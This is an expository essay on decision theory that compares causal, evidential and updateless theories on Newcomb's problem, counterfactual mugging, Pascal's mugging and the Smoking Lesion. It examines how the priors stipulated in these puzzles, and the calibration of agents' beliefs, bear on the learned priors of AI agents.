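# Stipulated Priors in Decision-Theory Thought Experiments and What They Imply for AI Agents

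## The decision theories, the four puzzles and the idea of a prior

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose when it cannot be sure what its choices will lead to. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed several rival theories, which agree about almost all everyday choices but disagree about a few unusual ones. Many of the unusual cases involve a being that can predict what the agent will do. Nobody meets such beings in ordinary life, so for half a century the debate has relied largely on thought experiments, in which an author describes a situation in a paragraph or two and readers work out what each theory recommends.

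Such a puzzle also fixes the probabilities, for example that the predictor is right 99 times in 100 or that the coin is fair. By stipulation, the agent in the puzzle believes these probabilities and they are correct. A real agent, such as a person who meets a stranger with two boxes or an AI system that reads a message about a coin toss, has to judge from earlier experience how far to trust the description, and may arrive at quite different probabilities. It is an open question whether the action a decision theory recommends in the puzzle is still the right one for an agent that has to work out what situation it is in.

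Writers on the subject have occasionally noticed the gap. In July 2009, in *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a contributor to the web forum LessWrong worked through the usual calculation for one of the puzzles below and asked "where did the 0.5s come from". They come from the word of the being who tossed the coin. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complained that decision theorists call their probabilities subjective but leave open how these relate to the objective facts. One of his examples is a 2020 paper in which Levinstein and Soares assume that the agent already has degrees of confidence. Sjölander's own formalism has a separate variable for the agent's model of the world, which allows the model to be wrong.

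### Prior, expected value, policy

A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before it takes a given body of evidence into account. Bayes' rule turns it into the probabilities the agent should hold afterwards. For a hypothesis h and evidence e,

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Here P(h) is the prior probability of the hypothesis, P(e | h) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(e) is the average probability of the evidence across all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. Suppose an agent assigns a 10% probability to a coin having two heads and 90% to it being fair. One toss that lands heads raises the 10% to about 18%, and ten heads in a row raise it to about 99%. If the agent had started at zero, no number of heads would have raised the probability, because the rule multiplies by the prior.

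The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Decision theorists measure value with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number. In most of the puzzles, this number can be an amount in dollars. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every possible observation. For example, "take an umbrella if the sky is grey, otherwise leave it" is a policy, and taking the umbrella on a particular grey morning is an action it assigns.

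### Three theories

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, put the main theories into a common notation. In a slightly simplified form, with U for utility, E for expected value, a for an act, o for what the agent has observed and π for a policy:

- Causal decision theory (CDT) maximises E[U | do(a), o]: choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value.
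- Evidential decision theory (EDT) maximises E[U | a, o]: choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on the agent's choosing it.
- Updateless decision theory (UDT) maximises E[U | π]: follow the policy that looks best from the prior, whatever the agent has observed since.

The "do" in the formula for CDT comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe the operation in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. One draws the situation as a graph with arrows from causes to effects, cuts every arrow that leads into the agent's act, sets the act to a, and traces the effects. EDT keeps the arrows, so the act still carries information about its causes. Suppose a gene causes both a taste for smoking and a tendency to cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smokers as a group then have more cancer. The expectation conditional on smoking reflects this,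 but the expectation under do(smoking) does not, because the cut has removed the link to the gene. EDT also requires the agent to give every act it considers a probability above zero, because otherwise the conditional expectation involves a division by zero.

CDT and EDT are both updateful: they evaluate acts after updating on everything observed. Wei Dai (2009) first set out UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, and its formula omits the observation o. The agent can still respond to what it observes, because a policy can prescribe different acts for different observations. In Dai's example, an agent must forecast each draw from an urn of five red and five white balls. The best policy, judged before any ball is drawn, is to answer with the share of red among the remaining balls, so after two reds the agent says 3/8, as Bayes' rule would. But when the updateless agent evaluates a policy,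 it still counts worlds that its observations have ruled out, if the policy affects what happens there.

Dai's first version chose one output at a time. He later changed it to choose a whole policy, for a reason that the Alignment Forum's *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates with a coin. Someone shows the agent the result of a toss and offers it $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have answered differently on seeing the other side. An agent that picks single outputs may settle on $10, if it expects its counterpart to do the same. An agent that picks the policy takes $20 on both sides. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the revised rule as

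EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where f is a policy, the sum runs over possible histories E of all the programs the agent cares about, and M(f, E) is the probability of those histories if the agent's algorithm implements f. M is where the prior goes in. Dai called it a "mathematical intuition" and did not say how it works, so UDT needs its probabilities from outside just as CDT and EDT do.

Writers disagree about whether E[U | π] should condition on the policy, as EDT conditions on acts, or intervene on it. The Alignment Forum article reads UDT as conditioning on the policy, while MacDermott and colleagues prefer to read Dai as intervening on a logical fact, the output of the agent's algorithm. The two readings give the same answers on the puzzles that follow.

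### The four puzzles

William Newcomb, a Californian physicist, devised the oldest of the four puzzles. It reached the philosopher Robert Nozick through a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969).

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. The small one holds $1,000. The large one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and the agent cannot see which. The agent can take only the large box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the large box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing.

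Nozick wrote only that the prediction will "almost certainly" be correct, while later authors give a percentage. His agent has grounds for thinking so because the being has often predicted the agent's choices, never wrongly as far as the agent knows, and has often predicted those of similar people in the same situation. The confidence in the original puzzle thus rests on a track record, though nobody in the story has to collect it. With the now common figure of 99%, the expected value under EDT is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for the large box alone and 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 for both boxes. Under CDT, the probability p of a full box is held fixed, since the act cannot change what is already inside. The expected values are then p × $1,000,000 for the large box alone and p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 for both, so two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of p.

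Nozick presented Newcomb's problem as a conflict between two principles, according to a Cambridge University Press *Preface to this edition* (2016). One is the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of expected utility, which weights payoffs by their probability given the act, as EDT does. The other is dominance, the rule of preferring an act that does better however the world turns out to be. Nozick found that people "seem to divide almost evenly" over the problem, with each side thinking the other silly. Opinion was still divided in a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, in which 39.0% of professional philosophers took both boxes and 31.2% took one.

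The transparent-boxes puzzle uses the same amounts but lets the agent look into both boxes before choosing. The large box is full only if the predictor has forecast that the agent, on seeing it full, would leave the small one. The forecast covers only this case because an agent could otherwise falsify any forecast by doing the opposite. An agent that sees the million can get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Judged from the prior, with a predictor that is 99% accurate, always taking both boxes has an expected value of $11,000. Leaving the small box when the large one is full, and taking the $1,000 when it is empty, has an expected value of $990,010.

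Vladimir Nesov introduced counterfactual mugging in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a predictor that the agent knows to be honest, has tossed a fair coin. It came up tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. After tails, paying only costs the agent $100. Nesov stipulates that the agent had no warning, so it could not have bound itself by contract, and that it will never meet Omega again.

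Pascal's mugging involves no predictor. A stranger asks for a small sum and makes an extravagant threat or promise. In the original version, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), the stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes. The number in the threat, 3↑↑↑↑3, is far larger still.

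In *Pascal's mugging*, Nick Bostrom (2009) made the arithmetic easier to follow. His Pascal maximises expected utility, measures utility in happy days, and sets no upper limit on it. The mugger wants Pascal's wallet, which is worth one happy day. Pascal assigns a probability of one in 10 quadrillion to the man having magic powers and keeping any promise he makes. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The offer's expected value is 100 happy days, which is more than the wallet is worth, so Pascal hands it over.

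The usual verdicts are these:

| Puzzle | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | take both boxes | take the large box alone | take the large box alone |
| Transparent boxes, large box visibly full | take both boxes | take both boxes | take the large box alone |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | refuse | refuse | pay $100 |
| Pascal's mugging, with unbounded utility | pay | pay | pay |

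The row for Pascal's mugging has the same entry for all three theories because the puzzle tests a practice they share, multiplying probabilities by utilities. Paying the mugger is supposed to cause the reward, so CDT and EDT give the same answer, and the policies of paying and refusing differ only in worlds where the mugger appears.

*Updateless Decision Theory* points out that the verdicts on counterfactual mugging assume the agent gives zero probability to being the copy that Omega runs to make its forecast. If the agent takes that possibility seriously, CDT and EDT may recommend paying too. A zero probability of this kind is part of the puzzle's prior, just as the fair coin is.

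### Stipulated, universal and learned priors

In the puzzles with a predictor, the author stipulates a prior that the agent shares and is right to share. Pascal's mugging differs a little because the agent supplies the probability. Bostrom's mugger asks Pascal for it, while Yudkowsky wanted the agent to calculate it from a prior fixed long before the mugger appeared.

The prior he had in mind is the universal prior, devised by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) defines it using a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. If the machine is given a program whose bits come from coin flips, the prior probability of a sequence of observations is the probability that the machine prints it. Any particular program of n bits has probability 2 to the power −n, so each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's weight,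 and every computable world gets some weight. The universal prior is the best-known example of a broad prior, one that gives some weight to a very large range of possible worlds so that the agent can learn which of them it is in.

Such a broad prior does surprisingly little harm to forecasts. Demski and Garrabrant compare Bayesian learning to dividing trust among experts. If an expert starts with a share w of the trust, the learner gives any sequence of evidence at least w times the probability that the expert gave it. Loss can be measured in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability given to what happened. The learner's total loss then exceeds the expert's by at most log₂(1/w). For a 100-bit program, which starts with a share of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, that limit is 100 bits over the whole future.

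Choosing well is harder to guarantee, because the existing proofs that an agent with this prior acts well require realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, and an agent smaller than the world it lives in cannot hold even one complete model of that world. The universal prior is therefore an ideal to reason with, roughly like a frictionless plane in physics. Dai wanted an even wider starting point for UDT and suggested all mathematical structures as the default.

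AI systems in use today have learned priors: the expectations that a trained system brings to a new situation as a result of its training. The word "prior" needs some care here, because a neural network holds no list of hypotheses with a weight beside each. It holds numerical parameters, which together fix how it responds to any input. In a language model the response is a probability for each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Multiplying these gives a probability for a whole text:

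P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

So the network defines a prior over texts, and its forecasts change as evidence comes in. If a passage reports 18 heads in 20 tosses of a coin, a capable model will usually give "heads" more than half the probability for the next toss, somewhat as if it had updated on the coin's bias. But nothing in its construction forces the updates to obey Bayes' rule, or to stay the same when the passage is reworded.

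Inferring a system's expectations from its choices is even harder. A model that takes only the large box may be treating the predictor as accurate or repeating an answer that was common in its training text.

A network's prior also depends on which evidence we set aside. If we set aside the training data, the prior is whatever the network's architecture, starting parameters and training method favour. If we set aside only the prompt, the prior is what the trained network would forecast before reading it. When a prompt's author stipulates that the predictor is right 99% of the time, the network receives that stipulation as text, and its forecasts may move all the way to 99%, part of the way, or hardly at all.

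## How a written puzzle is turned into a prior

A decision puzzle reaches its readers as a few sentences of English, but the formulas for CDT, EDT and UDT need a probability for every event that matters. The author states some of these probabilities and leaves readers to infer the rest. A typical puzzle fixes at least five things:

- The payoffs, usually as sums of money that the agent values in proportion to their size.
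- The conditional probabilities, such as a 99% chance that the predictor has forecast whichever choice the agent makes.
- The agent's certainty that the description is true. A real person who met Omega would suspect a trick, but the agent in the puzzle gives tricks a probability of zero.
- The absence of other relevant worlds. No other being rewards or punishes the agent for how it treats Omega.
- The moment to which the prior belongs. In counterfactual mugging this is just before the coin toss, although the agent first hears of the toss afterwards.

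Changing the conditional probabilities can change a verdict even when the payoffs stay the same. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, starts with the payoffs of Newcomb's problem and no predictor. EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes, which is $1,000 better whatever the large box contains. Once he adds a predictor that is right nine times in ten, EDT recommends taking only the large box, while CDT still recommends taking both. Applying CDT also requires knowing which events cause which, but authors seldom state these causal relations because the order of events usually makes them clear.

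### Rewinding the story

In counterfactual mugging, Omega tells the agent that the coin has landed tails. A reader who copied that sentence into the prior would give tails a probability of 1. Paying would then cost $100 for certain and bring nothing, so a UDT agent would refuse. A UDT agent pays only because someone has set the prior to the moment before the toss, with heads and tails at 50% each.

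The rewinding is selective. It removes the news about the coin but keeps Omega's honesty, the rule for the reward and the fact that Omega appears at all, though the agent may have learned all of these in the same minute. Nothing in the text marks which facts to remove. If h is the prior probability of heads, a policy of paying is worth

h × $10,000 − (1 − h) × $100

which is positive whenever h is above 1/101, or just under 1%. UDT would therefore pay even if the coin were heavily biased towards tails, but it would refuse at h = 0, which is what the literal reading gives.

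In Newcomb's problem, the agent has not yet seen anything that distinguishes one outcome from another, so the description can serve as the prior as it stands.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher who works on UDT, thinks this step deserves separate study. An author can remove the ambiguity by writing out the prior, but then the agent would have to start with exactly that prior and face the puzzle immediately, which Demski finds unrealistic. He also notes that when a listener resists Newcomb's problem, people add a backstory: society has watched Omega do this for years, the cases are well documented, and nobody has ever caught it in a mistake. Demski thinks these details matter even if the puzzle already stipulates the predictor's accuracy, because an agent that did not start with the stipulated prior would need such evidence to reach it. Whether an updateless agent could use that evidence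 is a separate problem.

### Advice and design

In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski asks what it means to put an agent into a decision problem, and contrasts two views of what decision theory is for. On the advice stance, the theorist recommends an act to an agent that already has beliefs and desires. On the design stance, the theorist builds a procedure for making choices and judges it by how well it does across many problems.

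An adviser can work with a decision-point, which is Demski's term for the agent's probabilities and utilities at one moment (its subjective state), together with the acts open to it. A decision procedure is a function that takes a decision-point and returns an act. Demski reserves "decision problem" for a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a world, possibly with some randomness. Like a test program, this function can run the procedure on one or more decision-points and use the acts it returns, but it cannot inspect the procedure's code.

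In the transparent-boxes puzzle with a perfect predictor, the program first runs the agent's decision procedure on the decision-point "the large box is full". If the output is to leave the small box, the program fills the large one, runs the procedure again on what the agent now sees, and returns a world in which the agent has $1,000,000. If the output is to take both, the program leaves the large box empty and the agent ends up with $1,000 at most. An adviser who looks only at the decision-point sees an agent in front of a full box who would get $1,000 more by taking both.

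Sjölander reaches a similar standard from statistics. He scores a decision theory by the average utility that would result if someone intervened to make a whole population follow it. For Newcomb's problem, the score depends on how much more likely the predictor would be to forecast two-boxing if people followed CDT than if they followed EDT, which the usual story leaves vague. Assuming that EDT agents take one box, CDT scores higher only if that difference is smaller than the small prize divided by the large one, here 0.001. A predictor that used only age and education might not detect a change in someone's decision theory, in which case the difference would be zero and CDT would score higher.

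A defender of CDT can accept such scores and still deny that they settle what to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a compromise in which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, though taking one box is still irrational. Policies and acts would then need separate evaluations. Demski objects that an agent is a collection of choices with a shared purpose, and that good advice should not make some of those choices work against others. The compromise would be hard to maintain when writing an agent's program, since the same program has to govern both the disposition and the act.

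### The Smoking Lesion

Demski's main example of a defective problem is the Smoking Lesion, in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer but smoking itself is harmless. The agent enjoys smoking and knows that it is correlated with cancer. On the usual account, a CDT agent smokes because smoking does not cause cancer, and an EDT agent abstains because smoking is evidence of cancer.

Suppose that half the population carries the lesion, and that 90% of carriers smoke but only 10% of other people do. Then 90% of smokers carry the lesion, compared with 10% of non-smokers. An agent that enjoys smoking, follows CDT and knows both facts about itself can predict that it will smoke whether or not it has the lesion. Its smoking is therefore no evidence about its genes, and its probability of carrying the lesion should stay at 50%, even though 90% of other smokers carry it. If everyone enjoyed smoking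 and followed CDT, everyone would smoke, and the 90% figure would be false for the population too. So an agent that knows it follows CDT must either disbelieve the statistics or believe that they do not apply to it.

Sjölander makes the same point with an equation in which smoking can depend on a person's decision theory, model of the world, lesion status and other factors. If the person follows CDT or EDT, the theory and the model of the world fully determine whether they smoke, so the lesion can affect smoking directly only in people who follow neither theory. Sjölander's framework also allows a lesion that changes people's theories or their models of the world, though he leaves this out of his main example.

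According to MacDermott and colleagues, philosophers question whether the Smoking Lesion is well-defined. It is also one of the few cases in which conditioning on a policy and intervening on it seem to lead to different choices.

### Two definitions of calibration

Demski argues that the Smoking Lesion is not calibrated for CDT, because the agent's stipulated beliefs do not match what happens when a CDT agent faces the problem. He thinks it is unfair to misdescribe a situation to an agent and then fault its answer. Both of his definitions of calibration are relative to a decision procedure, so a problem can be calibrated for one agent and miscalibrated for another.

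Observation calibration ties each run of the procedure to an observation o. The agent's probabilities must equal the true ones given that observation:

P_agent(x) = P_world(x | o) for every event x, whenever P_world(o) > 0

Here P_world is the distribution of worlds that results from putting this procedure into the problem. The Smoking Lesion fails the condition for CDT because the agent is supposed to believe that 90% of smokers like itself carry the lesion, but the true figure among CDT agents is 50%. The transparent boxes problem satisfies the condition. With a perfect predictor, an agent that would take both boxes never faces a full large box, so that observation has probability zero and the condition does not apply. An agent that would leave the small box does face a full large box and correctly believes it is full.

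Subjective-state calibration also applies inside a predictor's forecast. Whenever the procedure runs with a given set of beliefs, those beliefs must match the facts in the runs where they occur. The simplest version of the transparent boxes problem fails this requirement, because the predictor makes its forecast by running the agent with the belief that the large box is full, and that belief is false if the agent would take both boxes. Demski fixes this by letting the predictor consult an agent that believes only that the box appears full and assigns a calibrated probability to its being full. This agent knows that it may exist only in the forecast, which can give it a reason to leave the small box even though it updates in the ordinary way.

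The repair requires a rule for counting an agent that appears twice in the same world, once in the forecast and once in front of the boxes. Philosophers disagree about which rule to use, and Demski dislikes having to build one into a definition. He also notes that Omega could disrupt subjective-state calibration just by imagining the agent in another situation and doing nothing with the result. This would not affect observation calibration.

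Demski leans towards observation calibration because it seems more general. Superconditioning can redescribe almost any change of belief as a Bayesian update in a larger space of possibilities, provided that no probability rises from zero. Nearly every problem that is calibrated in the subjective-state sense can therefore also count as observation-calibrated. Translating in the other direction appears to require weaker predictors, though Demski says he could be persuaded that the two definitions are equally expressive.

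If we use observation calibration and judge procedures by their average results, it is best to leave the small box and to pay Omega after tails, as UDT recommends. Subjective-state calibration is more favorable to updateful theories. Demski also allows for an agent that refuses to pay Omega because it cares only about money in the actual world. The toss helps determine which world such an agent cares about, so averaging over heads and tails would misstate its goals, and giving it a prior that treats the coin as fair would not be enough to make it pay.

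Calibration assumes that the problem yields a world for every procedure. The transparent-boxes problem fails this condition if the predictor forecasts the act itself, whatever the agent turns out to see, because some policies make every such forecast wrong. MacDermott and colleagues attribute the failure to a loop in which the prediction and the act depend on each other. Their rule is that a prediction should depend on the agent's policy instead. The puzzle's author can then choose any probabilities for the prediction given the policy, and for the act given the prediction, without creating a loop. MacDermott and colleagues also mention forbidding the policies that cause the failure, but a designer could then no longer compare all procedures on the same problem.

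The agent's probabilities for its own acts pose another problem. If an agent is certain to abstain from smoking, a calibrated state gives smoking a probability of zero, and EDT cannot evaluate that option. The philosopher Isaac Levi denied that someone who is deliberating has any probabilities for the acts under consideration. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Joyce answers that a deliberating agent may have such probabilities, but that bets measure them poorly because a bet on one's own act may change the act.

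One of Demski's remedies is a trembling hand, a small chance that the agent performs any given act by accident. This can reverse EDT's usual recommendation to abstain in the Smoking Lesion. Suppose that EDT agents all mean to abstain, but one in a thousand slips and smokes, carriers and non-carriers equally often. Smokers among these agents are then no more likely than abstainers to carry the lesion, so EDT recommends smoking. If carriers slipped more often, the correlation would return and EDT could again recommend abstaining.

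Demski does not conclude that authors should discard every miscalibrated problem. If a procedure cannot get into a situation, the mistake it would supposedly make there does not count against it. He usually counts the inability in the procedure's favour, as when a policy prevents a bad situation, but he allows that it sometimes reflects badly on the procedure.

### The tickle defence and Lewis's reply

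Defenders of EDT had another route to smoking, known as the tickle defence. Suppose the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, the "tickle". An agent who notices the craving has received the bad news before choosing. If 90% of people with the craving carry the lesion, whether or not they smoke, then abstaining does nothing to improve the agent's outlook:

P(lesion | craving and smoking) = P(lesion | craving)

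Once the agent knows about the craving, the act provides no further evidence about the lesion (the craving "screens off" the lesion from the act). EDT then recommends smoking, as CDT does.

A common cause need not produce a noticeable craving, so the philosopher Ellery Eells proposed a more general version. As Huttegger explains, Eells assumed that a common cause can lead a rational agent to an act only by giving it beliefs and desires that make the act look best. A proposition that states those beliefs and desires, called a metatickle, can then replace the craving in the argument. If the agent knows its own beliefs and desires, its act gives it no further evidence about the common cause. By the same argument, an agent following EDT would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, though the argument may fail if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does.

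Huttegger finds Eells's account of deliberation incomplete because the basic argument leaves open whether the relevant beliefs are those the agent starts with or those it reaches by thinking the problem through. An agent's inclination towards an act is evidence about the state of the world, so it can change the expected values, which can then change the inclination. The philosopher Brian Skyrms showed that this kind of deliberation does not reliably make EDT and CDT agree, even under Eells's assumptions. Huttegger changes one assumption that Skyrms and Eells shared and obtains models in which the two theories agree in more cases. In these models, they conflict only when the agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out its choices.

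David Lewis, an early defender of CDT, accepted part of the tickle defence. In *Causal decision theory* (1981) he granted that if full rationality includes self-knowledge, a fully rational agent cannot face a Newcomb problem. But he argued that people with imperfect self-knowledge also have to make decisions, and that decision theory should be able to cover what it is rational for them to do. Someone who cannot detect the craving may get evidence from the act, so EDT can still recommend giving up a harmless pleasure merely to avoid bad news, the mistake Lewis wanted a theory to rule out.

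Demski sees this as a reply from the advice stance. He answers that a designer does not put flaws into a design on purpose, and that an agent that cannot inspect its beliefs can still learn about itself from its actions. This seems only partly convincing for AI systems. Developers train a neural network without writing its beliefs by hand, so they cannot simply specify accurate self-knowledge, and Lewis's partly rational agent may be common. Demski grants that calibration is often unrealistic. Agents can be badly mistaken about their circumstances, and Bayesian updating does not guarantee that they will become calibrated. He would give up the calibration requirement only in exchange for a theory of how agents learn.

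### The prior that UDT still needs

Observation calibration favours UDT, but Demski concedes that UDT defines a best procedure for each observation-calibrated problem but no single procedure that is best for all of them. The agent does not get a prior from the problem, so the designer has to build one into the procedure. CDT and EDT, by contrast, need only the current decision-point.

The usual counterfactual mugging uses a fair coin, but another version could use a coin with a one-in-a-thousand chance of heads. In both versions, an agent that sees tails updates its probability of heads to zero, and CDT and EDT refuse to pay. Judged from before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 with the fair coin and −$89.90 with the biased one, so UDT should pay in the first case and refuse in the second. A UDT agent can't distinguish the two cases by the updated probabilities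 of heads and tails, because these are the same in both.

Using a prior is easy for designs that already include one, such as AIXI, an idealised agent that plans using the universal prior. It is harder for an agent that acquires new concepts, because its original prior may assign no probabilities to events described using those concepts. Demski suggests storing the prior in the agent's subjective state alongside its updated probabilities, so that the agent could revise it.

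He also regards it as an open question which mathematical truths a prior should include. In one variant of counterfactual mugging, Omega uses a binary digit of π instead of a coin. If the prior includes the digit that counts against the agent, the favourable outcome has probability zero and a UDT agent does not pay. If the prior gives each value of the digit a 50% probability, the agent pays. A reader can base the prior on what was known before a coin toss, but there was no time before the digit of π was settled, so the designer must decide how much mathematics the agent should treat as unknown.

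## Newcomb's problem: when the predictor's record becomes the agent's own probability

In Newcomb's problem, the disputed part of the prior is one number, the predictor's accuracy. Authors usually give it as a success rate, for example that the predictor has been right about 99% of the people it has examined. But the agent needs the probability that the large box is full given what this particular agent is about to do. Most treatments move from the success rate to the agent's own probability without comment. Radford Neal, a statistician, examined that step in detail in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), where he treats the predictor as someone with data, a method and limited information.

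### How accurate the predictor has to be

Let M be the large prize, K the small one and R the predictor's accuracy, which is the same for people who take one box and people who take both. Under EDT the two options are worth

V(one box) = R × M

V(both boxes) = K + (1 − R) × M

and one box is worth more when

R > 1/2 + K / (2M)

With the standard payoffs this threshold is 0.5005, so a predictor only slightly more accurate than a coin toss is enough for EDT to recommend giving up the $1,000. If the large prize is only ten times the small one, the threshold is 0.55.

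Under CDT, taking both boxes is better by K whatever the probability of a full box, so R does not affect the comparison. A CDT agent takes both boxes whether the predictor is right 51% or 99.99% of the time.

Nozick expected everyone to take both boxes if the predictor were only 60% accurate. Neal thinks Nozick was wrong about how people would behave, and points out that many later authors use 90%. The accuracy can also differ between the two choices, in which case EDT compares the average of the two figures with the same threshold. Suppose the predictor is right about 20% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. The average is 55%, so with the standard payoffs EDT recommends taking one box, although the agent is then 80% sure of getting nothing. The agent's probability of getting the million is 20% if it takes one box and 10% if it takes both.

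### Whether the story settles the probabilities

EDT needs the predictor's accuracy for one-boxers and for two-boxers separately, and a success rate for the whole population does not determine these. Suppose 95 people in 100 take both boxes and the predictor forecasts two-boxing for everybody. It is right 95% of the time, yet nobody who takes one box finds anything in it, so EDT recommends taking both. When the philosopher Robert Stalnaker first encountered the puzzle, he assumed that nearly everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could be about 90% accurate by always forecasting that.

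Levi argued in *Newcomb's many problems* (1978, first published in 1975) that, for this reason, the problem has no determinate solution. Neal answers that we can require the predictor to be right with the same probability R about one-boxers and about two-boxers. This seems a fair repair, since R then measures the predictor's skill and doesn't depend on how many people choose each option. But it adds an assumption to many versions of the story, including any that report only a long run of correct forecasts.

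Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, made a broader charge. Benford had worked with Newcomb, who told him he would take just the large box, because there was no point in fighting a God-like being. Their argument starts from two ways of factoring the joint probability of a choice y and a forecast g:

P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g)

Wolpert and Benford call the one-boxer Fearful and the two-boxer Realist. Fearful uses the upper line, in which the predictor sets P(g | y), its accuracy, and the agent sets P(y). Realist uses the lower line, in which the predictor sets P(g) and the agent picks probabilities for its choices that stay the same whatever the forecast was. Wolpert and Benford prove that these two setups are incompatible. For instance, if the agent takes both boxes with probability 3/4 regardless of the forecast, no forecast can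 match its choice every time. The conflict arises for any accuracy above one half, so they call the exact accuracy irrelevant and conclude that the story does not specify which of two games is being played.

Neal replies that the problem is interesting because the predictor has some skill, and that Realist's game drops this feature. A two-boxer does not need to assume that forecasts and choices are statistically independent, since they can correlate without either causing the other. CDT deliberately uses the unconditional probability that the box is full. I think this answers the charge against CDT, but Wolpert and Benford's proof still rules out one careless defence of two-boxing, in which the agent claims to be able to choose in a way that no forecast tracks while granting that the forecasts are good.

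### From the population to this agent

Neal lists thirteen conditions for a proper Newcomb problem, lettered (a) to (m). Two of them concern accuracy. Condition (i) says that an outside observer with data on past participants would find the predictor right with probability R, for one-boxers and two-boxers alike:

P_observer(correct | one box) = P_observer(correct | both boxes) = R

Condition (k) is about the participant, who knows a great deal that the observer does not:

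P_agent(correct | one box, B) = P_agent(correct | both boxes, B) = R

Here B is everything the participant knows that could be relevant, such as a childhood in an unusual sect, a headache, or an argument for two-boxing that came to mind a minute ago. Sjölander similarly distinguishes population frequencies from the agent's own model. EDT requires the probabilities in condition (k), but the record supplies only those in condition (i).

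A story that Viger, Hefer and Viger published in 2019 shows how easily a predictor's record can differ from the agent's own probability. Cassandra, an oracle who is right 99% of the time, interviews two contestants on a game show. A single working parent takes one box and wins $1,000,000. A philosophy graduate student takes both and wins $1,000. Viger, Hefer and Viger favour one-boxing and seem to be making fun of her. But she has told the host that Cassandra asked her only whether she was a graduate student in philosophy and, as Neal observes, she knows that such students overwhelmingly take both boxes. She can therefore work out before she chooses that the large box is empty. Taking it alone would get her nothing, so she should take both under EDT as well as CDT. Cassandra's 99% record holds for contestants in general, but it is not this student's probability of finding $1,000,000 if she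 takes one box.

Neal tries to repair the story by making the agent a new student who has not heard what her classmates think. She may then infer from her own choice what philosophy students usually do, and so what Cassandra predicted. But if she also used to be a military intelligence officer, she may doubt that she is typical. Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students without being good at predicting former intelligence officers.

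Self-knowledge can break condition (k) in another way. Suppose half the participants take one box with probability 0.8, the other half do so with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the groups apart perfectly. It forecasts each group's likelier choice, so it is right for 80% of those who take one box and 80% of those who take both. But a participant who has decided to take one box with probability 0.8 can deduce that the opaque box is full, whichever choice results. Nozick ruled out such cases by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who randomises.

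### A predictor without magic

Several philosophers have doubted that a proper Newcomb problem could arise. J. L. Mackie wrote in 1977 that no conceivable situation fully satisfies its natural specification. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, wrote in 2014 that the problem belongs to science fiction and that nobody has ever had to face it or ever will. Maitzen and Wilson (2003) argued that the circumstances supposed to define the problem lead to a regress. In 2018, José Luis Bermúdez issued a challenge to describe a case fully and give a convincing account of how a rational person could come to have the required conditional probabilities.

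Neal answers the challenge with a predictor that sorts people by ordinary facts such as birthplace, height, brain size and whether they have taken a philosophy course. Groups of people differ on average in nearly everything, so they very probably differ in how often they take one box.

In his worked example, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. If the predictor forecast the majority choice in each group, it would correctly predict 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. To be equally accurate for both types, it has to randomise, forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the small group and for a random 13.9% of the large group. It then correctly predicts 77.0% of each type. With the standard payoffs, the expected value under EDT is $770,000 for one box and $231,000 for both.

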